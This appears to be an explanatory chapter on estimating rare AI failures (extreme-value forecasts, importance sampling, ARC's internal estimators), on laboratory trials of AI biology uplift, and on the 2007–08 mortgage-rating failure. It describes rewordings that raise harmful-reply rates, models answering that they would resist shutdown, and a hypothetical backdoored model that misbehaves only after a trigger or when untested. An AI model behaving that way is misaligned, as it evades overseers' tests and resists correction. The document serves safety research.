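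## Forecasting failures rarer than any test can show

Even a deployment simulation with a million conversations can miss a failure that will turn up many times in a billion. Engineers who design a sea wall have a similar problem, because they may need to know how high the water will rise once in 1,000 years when they have only a century of records. They fit a curve to the highest floods on record and extend it. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, helps them choose the curve. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, used the theory to predict failures in a large set of queries from a much smaller test.

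### From a clean test to a curve

Jones and colleagues needed a graded measure, like the height of a flood, because a reply either contains dangerous instructions or doesn't. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request 9,999 times and comply the next time. The elicitation probability of a query is the probability that a reply to it shows the bad behaviour, which here is 1 in 10,000. If a developer asks 900 such queries once each, it will probably see 900 refusals, and the rule of three then only caps the average failure rate at about 1 in 300. The 900 elicitation probabilities contain much more information because they show how close each query came to producing the bad behaviour.

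The method tracks how the largest elicitation probabilities grow as the number of queries grows. Let p be the elicitation probability of a query. Its score is

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory allows three families of distribution for the largest values in big samples. If the scores belong to the Gumbel family, then for high scores

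ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

where a and b are constants and a is negative. Jones and colleagues estimate them by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. Let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds, so that S(Q(n)) = 1/n. Then

Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a,

and the forecast for the highest elicitation probability among n queries is exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

This means that when the worst elicitation probability is written as a power of ten, each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent by the same proportion. Suppose that in a test one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Two more tenfold steps take it to 2.67 and then 1.78, so the worst of 100,000 queries should elicit the failure about once in 60 attempts. If the one-in-1,000 query had reached only 10^−5, the same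 calculation would give about once in 3,000, so a few extreme queries can change the forecast greatly.

The theory doesn't guarantee that the scores belong to the Gumbel family. Jones and colleagues argue that they do by analogy with scaling laws, the regular curves that relate the effort spent training a model to its errors. Drawing more queries and keeping the most effective one is also a kind of optimisation, so its results might follow a similar curve. This analogy is a reason to try the method, but whether to trust it depends on how accurate its forecasts are.

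### How the forecasts did

For the main test, Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances and had an AI model write 100,000 queries for each. They tested the queries on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two base models Anthropic built them from. They mostly measured the probability of one particular sentence containing the key information, since they could calculate this without sampling thousands of replies. This probability is only a proxy, because a model can reveal the same information in many other words.

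When the worst of 90,000 queries was forecast from a test of 900, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all test sizes, the figure was 72%. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so the other 28% must have been off by more than three powers of ten on average, a factor of over 2,000. Most of these large misses probably involved probabilities that were tiny in both the forecast and reality, because the average absolute error was below 0.02. A developer still couldn't tell beforehand which forecasts would be among the 28%.

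The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. Underestimating less often is an advantage for safety work. In OpenAI's deployment simulations, by contrast, the largest errors were all underestimates. Larger tests also reduced the forecasting error. For the worst of 10,000 queries, the average error fell from a factor of about 140 with 100 test queries to about 19 with 1,000.

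Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller but more realistic test. They sampled hundreds of replies per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. The forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, but they extended no further than 10,000 queries. In some cases, the worst query in the test set produced the term less than half the time, while the worst in the larger set produced it more than half the time. The forecasts missed 25% of these cases, which are the ones where a developer would most want a warning.

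In another experiment, Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a business uses to adapt a model to its own use. They then asked it multiple-choice questions, such as whether it would resist a temporary shutdown. They used only tests in which no system prompt had made the misaligned answer more likely than the alternative, and forecast how often one would. These forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for the bell-curve forecasts. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does as an agent.

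These forecasts reached at most three powers of ten beyond the test. Jones and colleagues suggest that a forecast for billions of queries needs "only slightly more extrapolation". This seems optimistic, because going from 1,000 queries to a billion spans six powers of ten, twice as many as their longest forecasts, and the trend may depart from a line fitted to ten points. In a related experiment, they also found that the forecasts were slightly too high and that this bias grew as they extrapolated further.

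### Measuring the small probabilities

The method depends on measured elicitation probabilities, and estimating a probability of about 1 in 10,000 by sampling the model directly takes tens of thousands of replies to a single query. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce that number with importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model, sample replies from it, and correct for how rarely the real model would give them.

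To make the unsafe version, Angell and colleagues find a pattern in the model's internal activity that goes with refusing, and partly remove it. They then draw k replies x₁, …, x_k from this version and estimate the real model's probability of a harmful reply as

(1/k) · Σ h(x_i) · p(x_i)/q(x_i).

Here h(x_i) is 1 if an automated judge calls the reply harmful and 0 if not, p(x_i) is the probability that the real model would give that reply, and q(x_i) is the probability that the unsafe version would. Suppose half of the unsafe version's replies are harmful, and the real model is 5,000 times less likely to give each harmful reply. The estimate is then 0.5 × 1/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. On their benchmarks, Angell and colleagues matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies.

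The estimate is right on average, but a single run can be wrong. If the real model can give a kind of harmful reply that the unsafe version seldom gives, a few hundred samples will probably miss it and the estimate will be too low. If the version is too unsafe, it mostly gives replies that the real model almost never would, which makes the estimate noisy. Angell and colleagues therefore search for an unsafe version that keeps this noise low.

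Angell and colleagues also show that a single reply is a poor guide to whether a model will ever answer a request harmfully. They put 313 harmful requests to five openly available models, without trying to trick them. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, the judge grading the replies flagged at least one as harmful for 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Part of the increase may come from the judge's mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, there would be a 63% chance of at least one false alarm among 10,000 harmless replies. Angell and colleagues accept that such judges make mistakes, and for very rare failures the judge's error rate can matter more than the number of samples.

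### The worst of n queries

A developer also needs to know what will happen over many queries. Let F(τ) be the probability that a random query has an elicitation probability of τ or less, where τ is the level the developer considers dangerous. If users draw n queries independently from the same distribution, all of them stay at or below τ with probability F(τ)^n. The chance that at least one exceeds it is therefore

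1 − F(τ)^n.

Suppose one query in 100,000 exceeds the danger level τ, so F(τ) = 0.99999. The probability that a thousand queries include at least one dangerous query is 1 − 0.99999^1,000, or about 1%. It rises to 63% for 100,000 queries and 99.995% for a million. If the danger level is an elicitation probability of one half, a million queries also have a better than 99% chance of producing at least one harmful reply.

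An error in F(τ) matters more for small deployments than for very large ones. When Jones and colleagues forecast how often queries about dangerous substances would exceed such a level, they were off by a factor of about six on average. With an error of that size in either direction, the chance of at least one such query in a thousand could be anywhere from 0.17% to 6%, while in a million it would be at least 81%. A developer with a large deployment can therefore be fairly sure of getting dangerous queries, even if it can't say how common they are.

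To test the formula, Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each. They randomly split the resulting 7,725 queries into 30% for evaluation and 70% to stand in for deployment. They report that F(τ), estimated from the evaluation queries, reliably predicted the worst case among the deployment queries.

This was a fairly easy test. The deployment set was little more than twice the size of the evaluation set, and because the split was random, most requests would have had rewordings in both. Angell and colleagues also estimated F(τ) directly from the evaluation queries, without extrapolating beyond them. In the example where one query in 100,000 is dangerous, there is a 98% chance that their roughly 2,300 evaluation queries would include none. The estimate of F(τ) would then be exactly 1, and the forecast risk would be zero for any n. Angell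 and colleagues suggest, as a next step, combining their probability estimates with an extrapolation like that of Jones and colleagues. A developer would have to do this to forecast risk beyond the worst query in the sample.

Rewording a request could also change the risk greatly. The model Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful reply to one offensive request was 5 in a trillion, but it was 1.5 in 1,000 for a rewording with much the same meaning. In a subset of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply within 100 attempts to 11% of the original wordings and 61% of the worst rewordings. A developer that tests one wording of each dangerous question could therefore conclude that a model is far safer than it is.

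The method also requires access to the model's weights, which developers have for their own models but outsiders usually don't. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single replies from models that don't reason at length before answering. They explain how to extend it to long exchanges, but that needs a simulated user and hasn't been tried.

### Estimating the tail from inside the network

Both teams need a model, or an unsafe version of it, to show the bad behaviour at a measurable rate. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024), from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, proposes avoiding this requirement by estimating the probability of a catastrophic action from the network's internal structure, even if nobody has found an input that causes one.

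A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers called activations, one layer after another, until it reaches an output. The estimator describes the whole range of inputs statistically, for example by their averages and how they vary together, instead of running many inputs through the network. It then calculates how each layer changes that description and uses the final result to estimate the probability that a separate program, the catastrophe detector, would flag the output.

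In the proposal's example, the detector flags an action only if 20 internal features are active at once, and each is active for one input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability of a flag is (1/100)^20, or 10^−40, which is far too small to measure by sampling. This estimate depends almost entirely on the independence assumption. If some condition that occurs once in a million inputs activates all 20 features together, the true probability is at least 10^−6, or 10^34 times the estimate. The Center acknowledges this problem and gives an example in which two layers do the same calculation. A layer-by-layer estimate doesn't account for this connection and gives a probability of one half for an event that is certain.

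Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested early versions of the idea on language models with one, two and four layers. They chose outputs that occurred between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs, and ran more than four billion inputs to measure the true rates. They then limited each method to about 65,000 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these outputs even once.

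Their best internal method splits the activations just before the output into two uncorrelated parts. It then pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 real samples into about four billion artificial ones. This did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the rare output. Wu and Hilton scored each estimate q against the true probability p by

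p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

An estimate a thousand times too low gets a penalty of about 992, and one a thousand times too high gets about 6. The penalty depends only on how many times too low or too high the estimate is, so it still works for extremely rare events, unlike the scoring rule in OpenAI's study, where such events barely affected the score.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in internal methods because reasoning about a model can work even when searching for inputs fails. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from its input. Finding an input that produces a given code is practically impossible, but the code's probability is easy to estimate because the hash behaves as if it were random.

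In the Center's strongest result so far, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of a basic type of network with random weights without running any inputs through it. They prove that for sufficiently wide networks of fixed depth, their method reaches high accuracy faster than sampling by a factor equal to the width. In experiments with networks 256 units wide, it was about 1,000 times more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation when the networks had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times more accurate when they had four. With eight, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling.

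The advantage was greatest for rare events. Sampling is useless for events much rarer than 1 in 5,700 if there is only enough computation for about 5,700 samples. With the same computation, the new method's error stayed under 30% for events 100 times rarer than that, and it outperformed the alternatives for events up to nearly 10,000 times rarer.

These networks were untrained, though, and their inputs followed a bell curve. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* warns that treating a trained network as a random one would give a terrible estimate of its risk. Progress on trained networks is much slower. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny trained models, and the Center would consider matching sampling on one with 432 parameters "a major research breakthrough". Current commercial models have many billions of parameters.

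*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes how the Center now hopes to follow a model throughout its training. An estimator would record the structure that training adds and use it to calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure. Developers could then train the model to lower that probability. The Center has also set up a public contest to improve its algorithms, described in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. The contest offers at least $100,000 in prizes, but for work on random networks rather than trained ones.

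A critic's post, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, describes a problem that better mathematics may not solve. A plan to misbehave later may make no difference to how a model performs in training, so an estimator has to explain that plan while ignoring countless other details that also make no difference. In a later comment, someone who has returned to the Center claims to have much clearer answers to most such questions in 2026 than in 2025. For now, the programme can't produce an estimate for any model that people use.

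### When future queries are different

All these methods estimate risk for a given distribution of inputs, so their results apply to real use only if future inputs resemble the ones in that distribution. Jones and colleagues say plainly that they studied changes in the number of queries and not in their kind. A simple formula shows what can go wrong. Let w be the share of future queries that are of a kind missing from the sample, r₁ the failure rate on the kinds in the sample and r₂ the rate on the missing kinds. The overall failure rate is

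(1 − w)·r₁ + w·r₂.

Suppose r₁ is 1 in 10 million, but one future query in 1,000 is of a new kind (w) and 1 in 100 of those causes a failure (r₂). The overall rate is then about 1 in 100,000, a hundred times r₁. This result depends mostly on w and r₂, which are close to guesswork, as are the decisive inputs to Ord and colleagues' formula. Drawing more queries from the old distribution fixes the noise from having too few extreme queries, which was a large part of the error in the smaller tests, but it improves only the estimate of r₁.

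It does much less against determined attackers. The queries in Jones and colleagues' misuse test came from a fixed procedure that didn't adapt to the model's replies, whereas a real attacker keeps whatever works and changes the rest. Attackers also share their successes. If one query in 100,000 is dangerous, there is a 1% chance that any of a thousand users sending one independent query each will send a dangerous one, but a thousand people who copy a working query from a forum will all send one. Data on recent attacks would help, and a developer can also forecast from queries written by its own testers. But each sample reflects only the attacks of the past few weeks, and attackers will respond to whatever the developer fixes. Jones and colleagues also suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability in live use, which could warn of a change sooner than a count of failures.

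New tools are an easier problem. Old chats contain no evidence about them, but a limited release would supply the right kind of data, and the developer could then start forecasting again. But the developer has to sample the right unit, which for a failure like the Hugging Face attack is a whole round of testing. A developer that has run 20 rounds has very little to extrapolate from.

More data of the same kind does not help when a model misbehaves only under a condition absent from the sample. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the Center's work, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Every query that people send in 2026 could have an elicitation probability of practically zero, and the curve through the ten highest scores would look reassuring. A tester who thought to fake the date might expose the behaviour with a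 single query. If a model misbehaves only when nobody is testing it, further tests may just add cases in which it behaves well.

The Alignment Research Center's approach is meant for this kind of case, but it also needs an input distribution that gives the trigger some probability, however small. Testers can widen the distribution by adding random noise or by having other AI systems invent unusual situations. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* concedes that this won't always be enough. A deceptive model might wait for the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it expects somebody to solve one day, and no tester could produce that input in advance. The Center hopes eventually to understand the likely inputs as well as the model does, so that the estimate would also cover anything the model expects to encounter, but it has no working method for this.

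## Biological misuse: predictions from tests and a laboratory trial

OpenAI's worst forecasts were too low, but forecasters in 2025 overestimated how many beginners would succeed at biology laboratory work with help from AI models. The prediction mattered because high scores on written tests had led developers to take precautions against biological misuse.

### Written tests and precautionary ratings

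SecureBio, a non-profit, makes the Virology Capabilities Test, which has questions about why an experiment has gone wrong and how to fix it. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that about three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the parts of the test they took. METR (2026) reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute found that leading models could reliably write laboratory protocols for making viruses and bacteria.

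OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tightened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training to develop biological weapons. (Anthropic's precautions included the filters that it later found did not cover its contractors.) This is a weaker claim than saying that the models were dangerous. While experts still outscored the models, a developer could cite the test as evidence that a model was no substitute for an expert. Once the models outscored the experts, the test no longer supported a low risk rating, but it did not establish that the risk was high. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a more recent model, describes the test as a measure of practical virology knowledge.

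*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether beginners could use AI models' knowledge of biology. On eight sets of written and computer-based tasks, novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert comparison. The models often did better alone. On the virology test, novices with AI scored 28%, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61% by themselves. Some of that gap may come from newer models, but novices also seem to leave much of a model's knowledge unused.

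### From a test score to an epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* examines what such scores mean for the risk of an epidemic. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong track records estimated how likely people were to cause an epidemic that killed more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the virology test by early 2026. Most participants did not expect AI to reach that level before 2030, but o3 had done so by April 2025, before the study was published that July.

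Experts who expected to wait years for this score probably also imagined AI that was much more capable in other ways. The score may have come early because the test was easier for a model than they had thought, which is no reason to expect more epidemics. The early score therefore does not necessarily mean that the experts' estimate had become 1.5%.

A later survey fits this reading. Parry, Williams and colleagues' *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked 77 people a similar question after o3 had met the condition. Their median estimate was again 0.3%, even though the question now also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The comparison is rough because the mix of respondents was different, but it shows no sign of a fivefold rise.

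The experts' conditional answers are also hard to reconcile. Their median estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, but 1.5% if AI reached a certain score on a written test. Being able to make a virus should matter more than a test that gives only indirect evidence of that ability. Perhaps the experts thought that a model with such a score would also help skilled groups, but the difference may just be noise. Safeguards changed their estimate more. The median fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if developers stopped users from getting round the models' protections and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

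Nobody can check these estimates by waiting for epidemics. By the rule of three, excluding an annual risk of 1.5% would take about 200 years without an epidemic.

### The trial

A laboratory trial can test one of the assumptions behind such estimates in weeks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the non-profit Active Site ran from June to August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

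Participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory on five tasks that together model the work of making a virus. They received goals but no instructions, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from. The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was how many people completed the three core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed them, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group.

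Parry and colleagues collected predictions from their 77 respondents before anyone knew the result. The table gives the median predictions, the assumptions Hong and colleagues used to plan the trial, and the outcome.

| | Internet only | With AI models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial team's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
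| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The trial is strong evidence against the predicted success rates. If the true success rate with AI had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, it would have been below 1%.

The trial does not refute the predicted ratios. Most of the forecasts implied that AI would roughly double a novice's chance of success, and the trial's 95% interval for that ratio, 0.24 to 2.62, includes a doubling. The forecasters also overestimated how often novices without AI would succeed, so part of their error was underestimating how hard the work is for any beginner. The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual success rates but implied the smallest benefit from AI.

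Hong and colleagues acknowledge that low completion rates left the trial underpowered. Given the internet group's success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks.

### What the interval excludes

Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They chose this analysis after low completion rates had weakened the original one, so it deserves somewhat less weight than the registered result. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, the true ratio has a 95% probability of lying in that range.

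The interval includes a ratio of 1, which would mean AI made no difference, as well as a reduction of about a quarter and a doubling. The model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helped at least a little, so "no significant difference" probably does not mean "no help". A large average effect is unlikely, since there is only about a 2.5% chance that the ratio was above 2.62. Zhang and colleagues' interval for written and computer tasks starts at 2.63. The two studies used different people, tasks and measures, but together they are fairly good evidence that the on-screen results overstated how much AI helped in the laboratory.

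All of this concerns the average novice, but the risk of misuse could come mostly from a few who are unusually able or unusually good at getting useful answers from a model. If such people make up less than about 4% of novices, a group of 77 could easily include none of them, by the rule of three.

The trial also gave participants only eight weeks. In that time, the AI group got further than the internet group at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked and finished one of the core tasks about six days sooner, but this did not lead to more people completing the whole sequence. Someone with a year might benefit more from AI.

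### Wrong advice or unskilled hands?

Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons why strong test scores did not carry over to the laboratory trial. Experts write the test questions and can recognise a bad answer, while novices often cannot. The participants may also have used the models poorly. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But in the one task with enough successes to check, people who used the models more did not do better.

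In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at SecureBio and the RAND Corporation found a more specific cause. In one core task, many participants in the AI group went wrong in a part they could do entirely on a computer, choosing materials and a method. The original analysis had counted 56 of them as having requested the right materials. Only 12 (21%) completed the task, which suggested that lack of manual skill was the main obstacle. But the participants' notebooks showed that only 29 of the 56 had used a choice that could work, so the success rate in the hands-on part may have been as high as 41%.

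The mid-2025 models had often given wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose well despite bad advice may have been more capable in general. SecureBio also makes the virology test whose relevance the trial had put in doubt, so an independent check would be useful.

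If part of the barrier was bad advice, that part may disappear with the next model, but manual skill probably improves more slowly. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that even the need for manual skill offers limited protection, because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills.

### One link in the chain

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses past cases and expert judgement to convert test results into a risk of attack. Its worked example assumes two findings: that AI raises the share of science undergraduates able to make a complex pathogen, and that it gives significant help in a study of operational planning. A much simplified version of such a calculation is

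R = N · a · b · c,

where R is the expected number of epidemics a year, N is the number of people who try, a is the chance that they can plan an attack and obtain what they need, b is the chance that they then make the pathogen, and c is the chance that releasing it causes an epidemic.

The trial provides evidence about only part of b, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, and the participants did not have to join the steps into one continuous process. Suppose AI multiplies b by 1.4 but also doubles N, because more people think they could succeed, and doubles a by helping with plans. The risk then rises 5.6-fold, but even a perfectly accurate laboratory trial would measure only the factor of 1.4. The trial's result could also overstate the added risk, because even a large increase in b adds little to the absolute risk if hardly anybody tries or if released pathogens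 hardly ever spread.

Parry and colleagues' respondents seem to have treated the trial result as evidence about one link in the chain leading to a large outbreak. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their forecast of such an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, a small change compared with the original disagreement, in which a quarter of all respondents had put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more. Those who had predicted the trial best gave only slightly lower outbreak forecasts than the rest, so most of the disagreement was probably about other parts of the chain.

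### Skilled users and newer models

The trial studied novices, who may be the wrong group if most of the danger comes from users with some training. Suppose, with invented figures, that skilled people make up a tenth of those who try and succeed 30% of the time, while novices succeed 1% of the time. Skilled people then account for 77% of the successes, so doubling their chance of success would raise the total number of successes by 77%, compared with 23% for doubling the novices' chance.

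*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that AI may help people with basic university training in biology more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as capable of giving serious help with known types of weapons. It judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel weapons, but called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models. It added that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic's assessment does not contradict Hong and colleagues, who studied beginners using models about a year older, but it is another model-based estimate.

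A larger study also found little effect in biology, though it assessed only written plans. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, had 527 non-experts or teams plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, 139 of them in biology. Some used an unreleased Amazon model, and others had only the internet. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which ones had been written with the model. The model gave material help only with radiological plans, and Amazon added safeguards and tested it again before release.

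An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant, covered at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an existing one. This strict rule prevents false alarms but makes it easier to miss a real effect, which is the worse mistake in a safety test. The experts' grades are also predictions, because nobody carried out the plans.

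Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of this size with 2026 models or with skilled users. In METR's post, one of the trial's senior authors reports that the trial cost $1.9 million and that developers released four new frontier models while it ran. The author proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the written tests, and says that trials with experts will be much harder to design. Developers are also trying to make the tests more realistic. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because older tests may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work.

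Parry and colleagues' respondents expect that, in a repeat of the trial, 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks with 2026 models and 11% with 2030 models. In a group of 77, 7% is five or six people, too small an increase over the four in 2025 for a trial of the same size to detect. Such a trial could detect a rise to 25%. The respondents said that result, with the internet group still at 5%, would raise their median forecast of a large outbreak in 2028 to 0.7%.

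## Mortgage securities, 2007–2008

Investors in mortgage securities learned within about two years how accurate the rating agencies' estimates had been. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, reproduce the default rates that the agency Fitch used in its models in 2006. These rates gave a bond rated AAA, the top grade, a 0.19% chance of defaulting within ten years. By mid-2007, about 37,000 securities built from pooled loans had that grade in the United States. The agencies then downgraded AAA securities more than 11,000 times, according to Benmelech's *The Credit Rating Crisis*.

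### How two risky loans make one safe security

Banks pooled mortgages and sold investors claims on the borrowers' payments. They ranked the claims in layers called tranches. The junior layer absorbed the first losses, and the senior layer lost money only after losses had wiped out the layers below it.

Coval and colleagues' smallest example has two $1 loans. Each has a 10% chance of default and pays nothing if it defaults. A bank pools them and sells two claims of $1 each. The junior claim fails if either loan defaults, and the senior claim fails only if both do. If the loans are independent, the senior claim's risk is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If the loans always default together, its risk is 10%, the same as for a single loan.

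Between these extremes, let p be each loan's chance of default and ρ the correlation between the defaults, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always together). Then the chance that both default is

p² + ρ·p·(1 − p).

If the loans are independent, the junior claim fails 19% of the time and the senior claim 1%. With a correlation of 0.2, the senior claim fails 2.8% of the time. If the loans always fail together, each claim fails 10% of the time. Correlation changes how the expected loss is split between the two claims, but the expected loss on the whole pool stays at 20 cents.

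Larger pools make the top layer look safer, but they also make its rating depend more on the correlation between defaults. Suppose a claim fails only if five loans all default, and each has a 1 in 10 chance of defaulting. The claim's risk of failure is 1 in 100,000 if the defaults are independent and 1 in 10 if the loans all default together, so an error about the correlation alone can make the estimate too low by a factor of 10,000.

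A rating also leaves out whether a default is more likely in good or bad economic times. Pooling loans removes most of the risk from individual borrowers' bad luck but leaves the risk that the whole economy does badly. Coval and colleagues therefore compare senior layers to catastrophe bonds, which pay reliably except in a disaster. A company's bond with the same rating might default in any year because of a bad product, while a senior layer tends to default when the investor's other assets are also doing badly.

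### Packaging the layers again

Banks found the middle layers harder to sell, so they pooled them and cut the pool into new layers, creating a collateralised debt obligation (CDO). Banks also made CDOs from company loans and bonds. In the two-loan example, a junior claim fails 19% of the time. If a bank pools two such claims from separate pairs of loans, the new senior claim fails only if both junior claims fail. This happens 3.6% of the time if the pairs are independent, but 19% of the time if they fail together. The bank has made a security that looks fairly safe from the worst part of the original pools, but its safety depends on the correlation between loans within each pair and the correlation between the pairs.

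Coval and colleagues simulated this on a larger scale. They built 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting over five years and would lose half its value if it did. The default correlation within each pool was 0.2. The junior layer took losses up to 6% of the pool, the middle layer took those from 6% to 12%, and the senior layer took the rest. Then they pooled the 40 middle layers and divided that pool into layers at the same points. The table shows the ratings that the layers would warrant if the bonds were riskier than expected.

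| Layer | Default probability 5% (as assumed) | 7.5% | 10% | 12.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, senior | AAA | AAA | A range | BBB range |
| Original, middle | BBB− | B range | CCC | CC |
| Repackaged, senior | AAA | AAA | AAA | B range |
| Repackaged, middle | AAA | BBB range | Below the scale | Below the scale |

If the default probability is 7.5% instead of 5%, the underlying bonds stay in much the same rating range, but the repackaged middle layer drops from AAA to the BBB range. At 10%, the middle layer loses half its expected value. The repackaged senior layer is still rated AAA at 10% but falls to the B range at 12.5%, so an analyst who tried only moderately bad assumptions would have found nothing wrong with it.

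Even these results understate the risk of the repackaged layers, because Coval and colleagues treated defaults in different pools as independent. Defaults in real mortgage pools depended on the same house prices.

### A correlation of 0.3

The rating agencies had few past defaults to guide their choice of a correlation for mortgage securities. *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (MacKenzie, 2011) reconstructs that choice from documents and 87 interviews. Standard & Poor's used 0.3 for mortgage securities of the same type, and Moody's used a figure close to that. Each of the two rated between 85% and 95% of all CDOs.

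The correlation went into a model called a Gaussian copula, which draws a random value for each asset and counts the asset as defaulted if its value falls below a cut-off. The correlation is between these values rather than between the defaults, so the formula for two loans doesn't apply to it directly. For two loans that each have a 10% chance of default, a correlation of 0.3 gives the senior claim a risk of about 2.2%, and a correlation of 0.8 gives about 5.6%.

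The agencies' assumed correlation of 0.3 looked cautious at the time. One study of losses on pairs of American mortgage pools from 1995 to 2002 had found an average correlation of only 0.06. House prices had not fallen substantially nationwide since the Great Depression, so the record contained almost no examples of the event that would make mortgages fail together. An analyst who trusted the record over the agencies' judgement would have chosen a lower correlation and understated the risk even more.

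MacKenzie also found a better estimate of correlation that nobody used. Around 2006, some CDO specialists at one agency, out of intellectual curiosity, traced a set of securities back to the underlying mortgages and simulated those directly. They found a correlation of about 0.8 between the middle layers. Another interviewee said that even an assumed correlation of 0.5 would have made CDOs built from middle layers unprofitable. The specialists never wrote up their work because they knew their method was crude and rating mortgage CDOs was not their job at that point. The people who had the evidence did not make the decision, which was also the case at OpenAI before the July attack.

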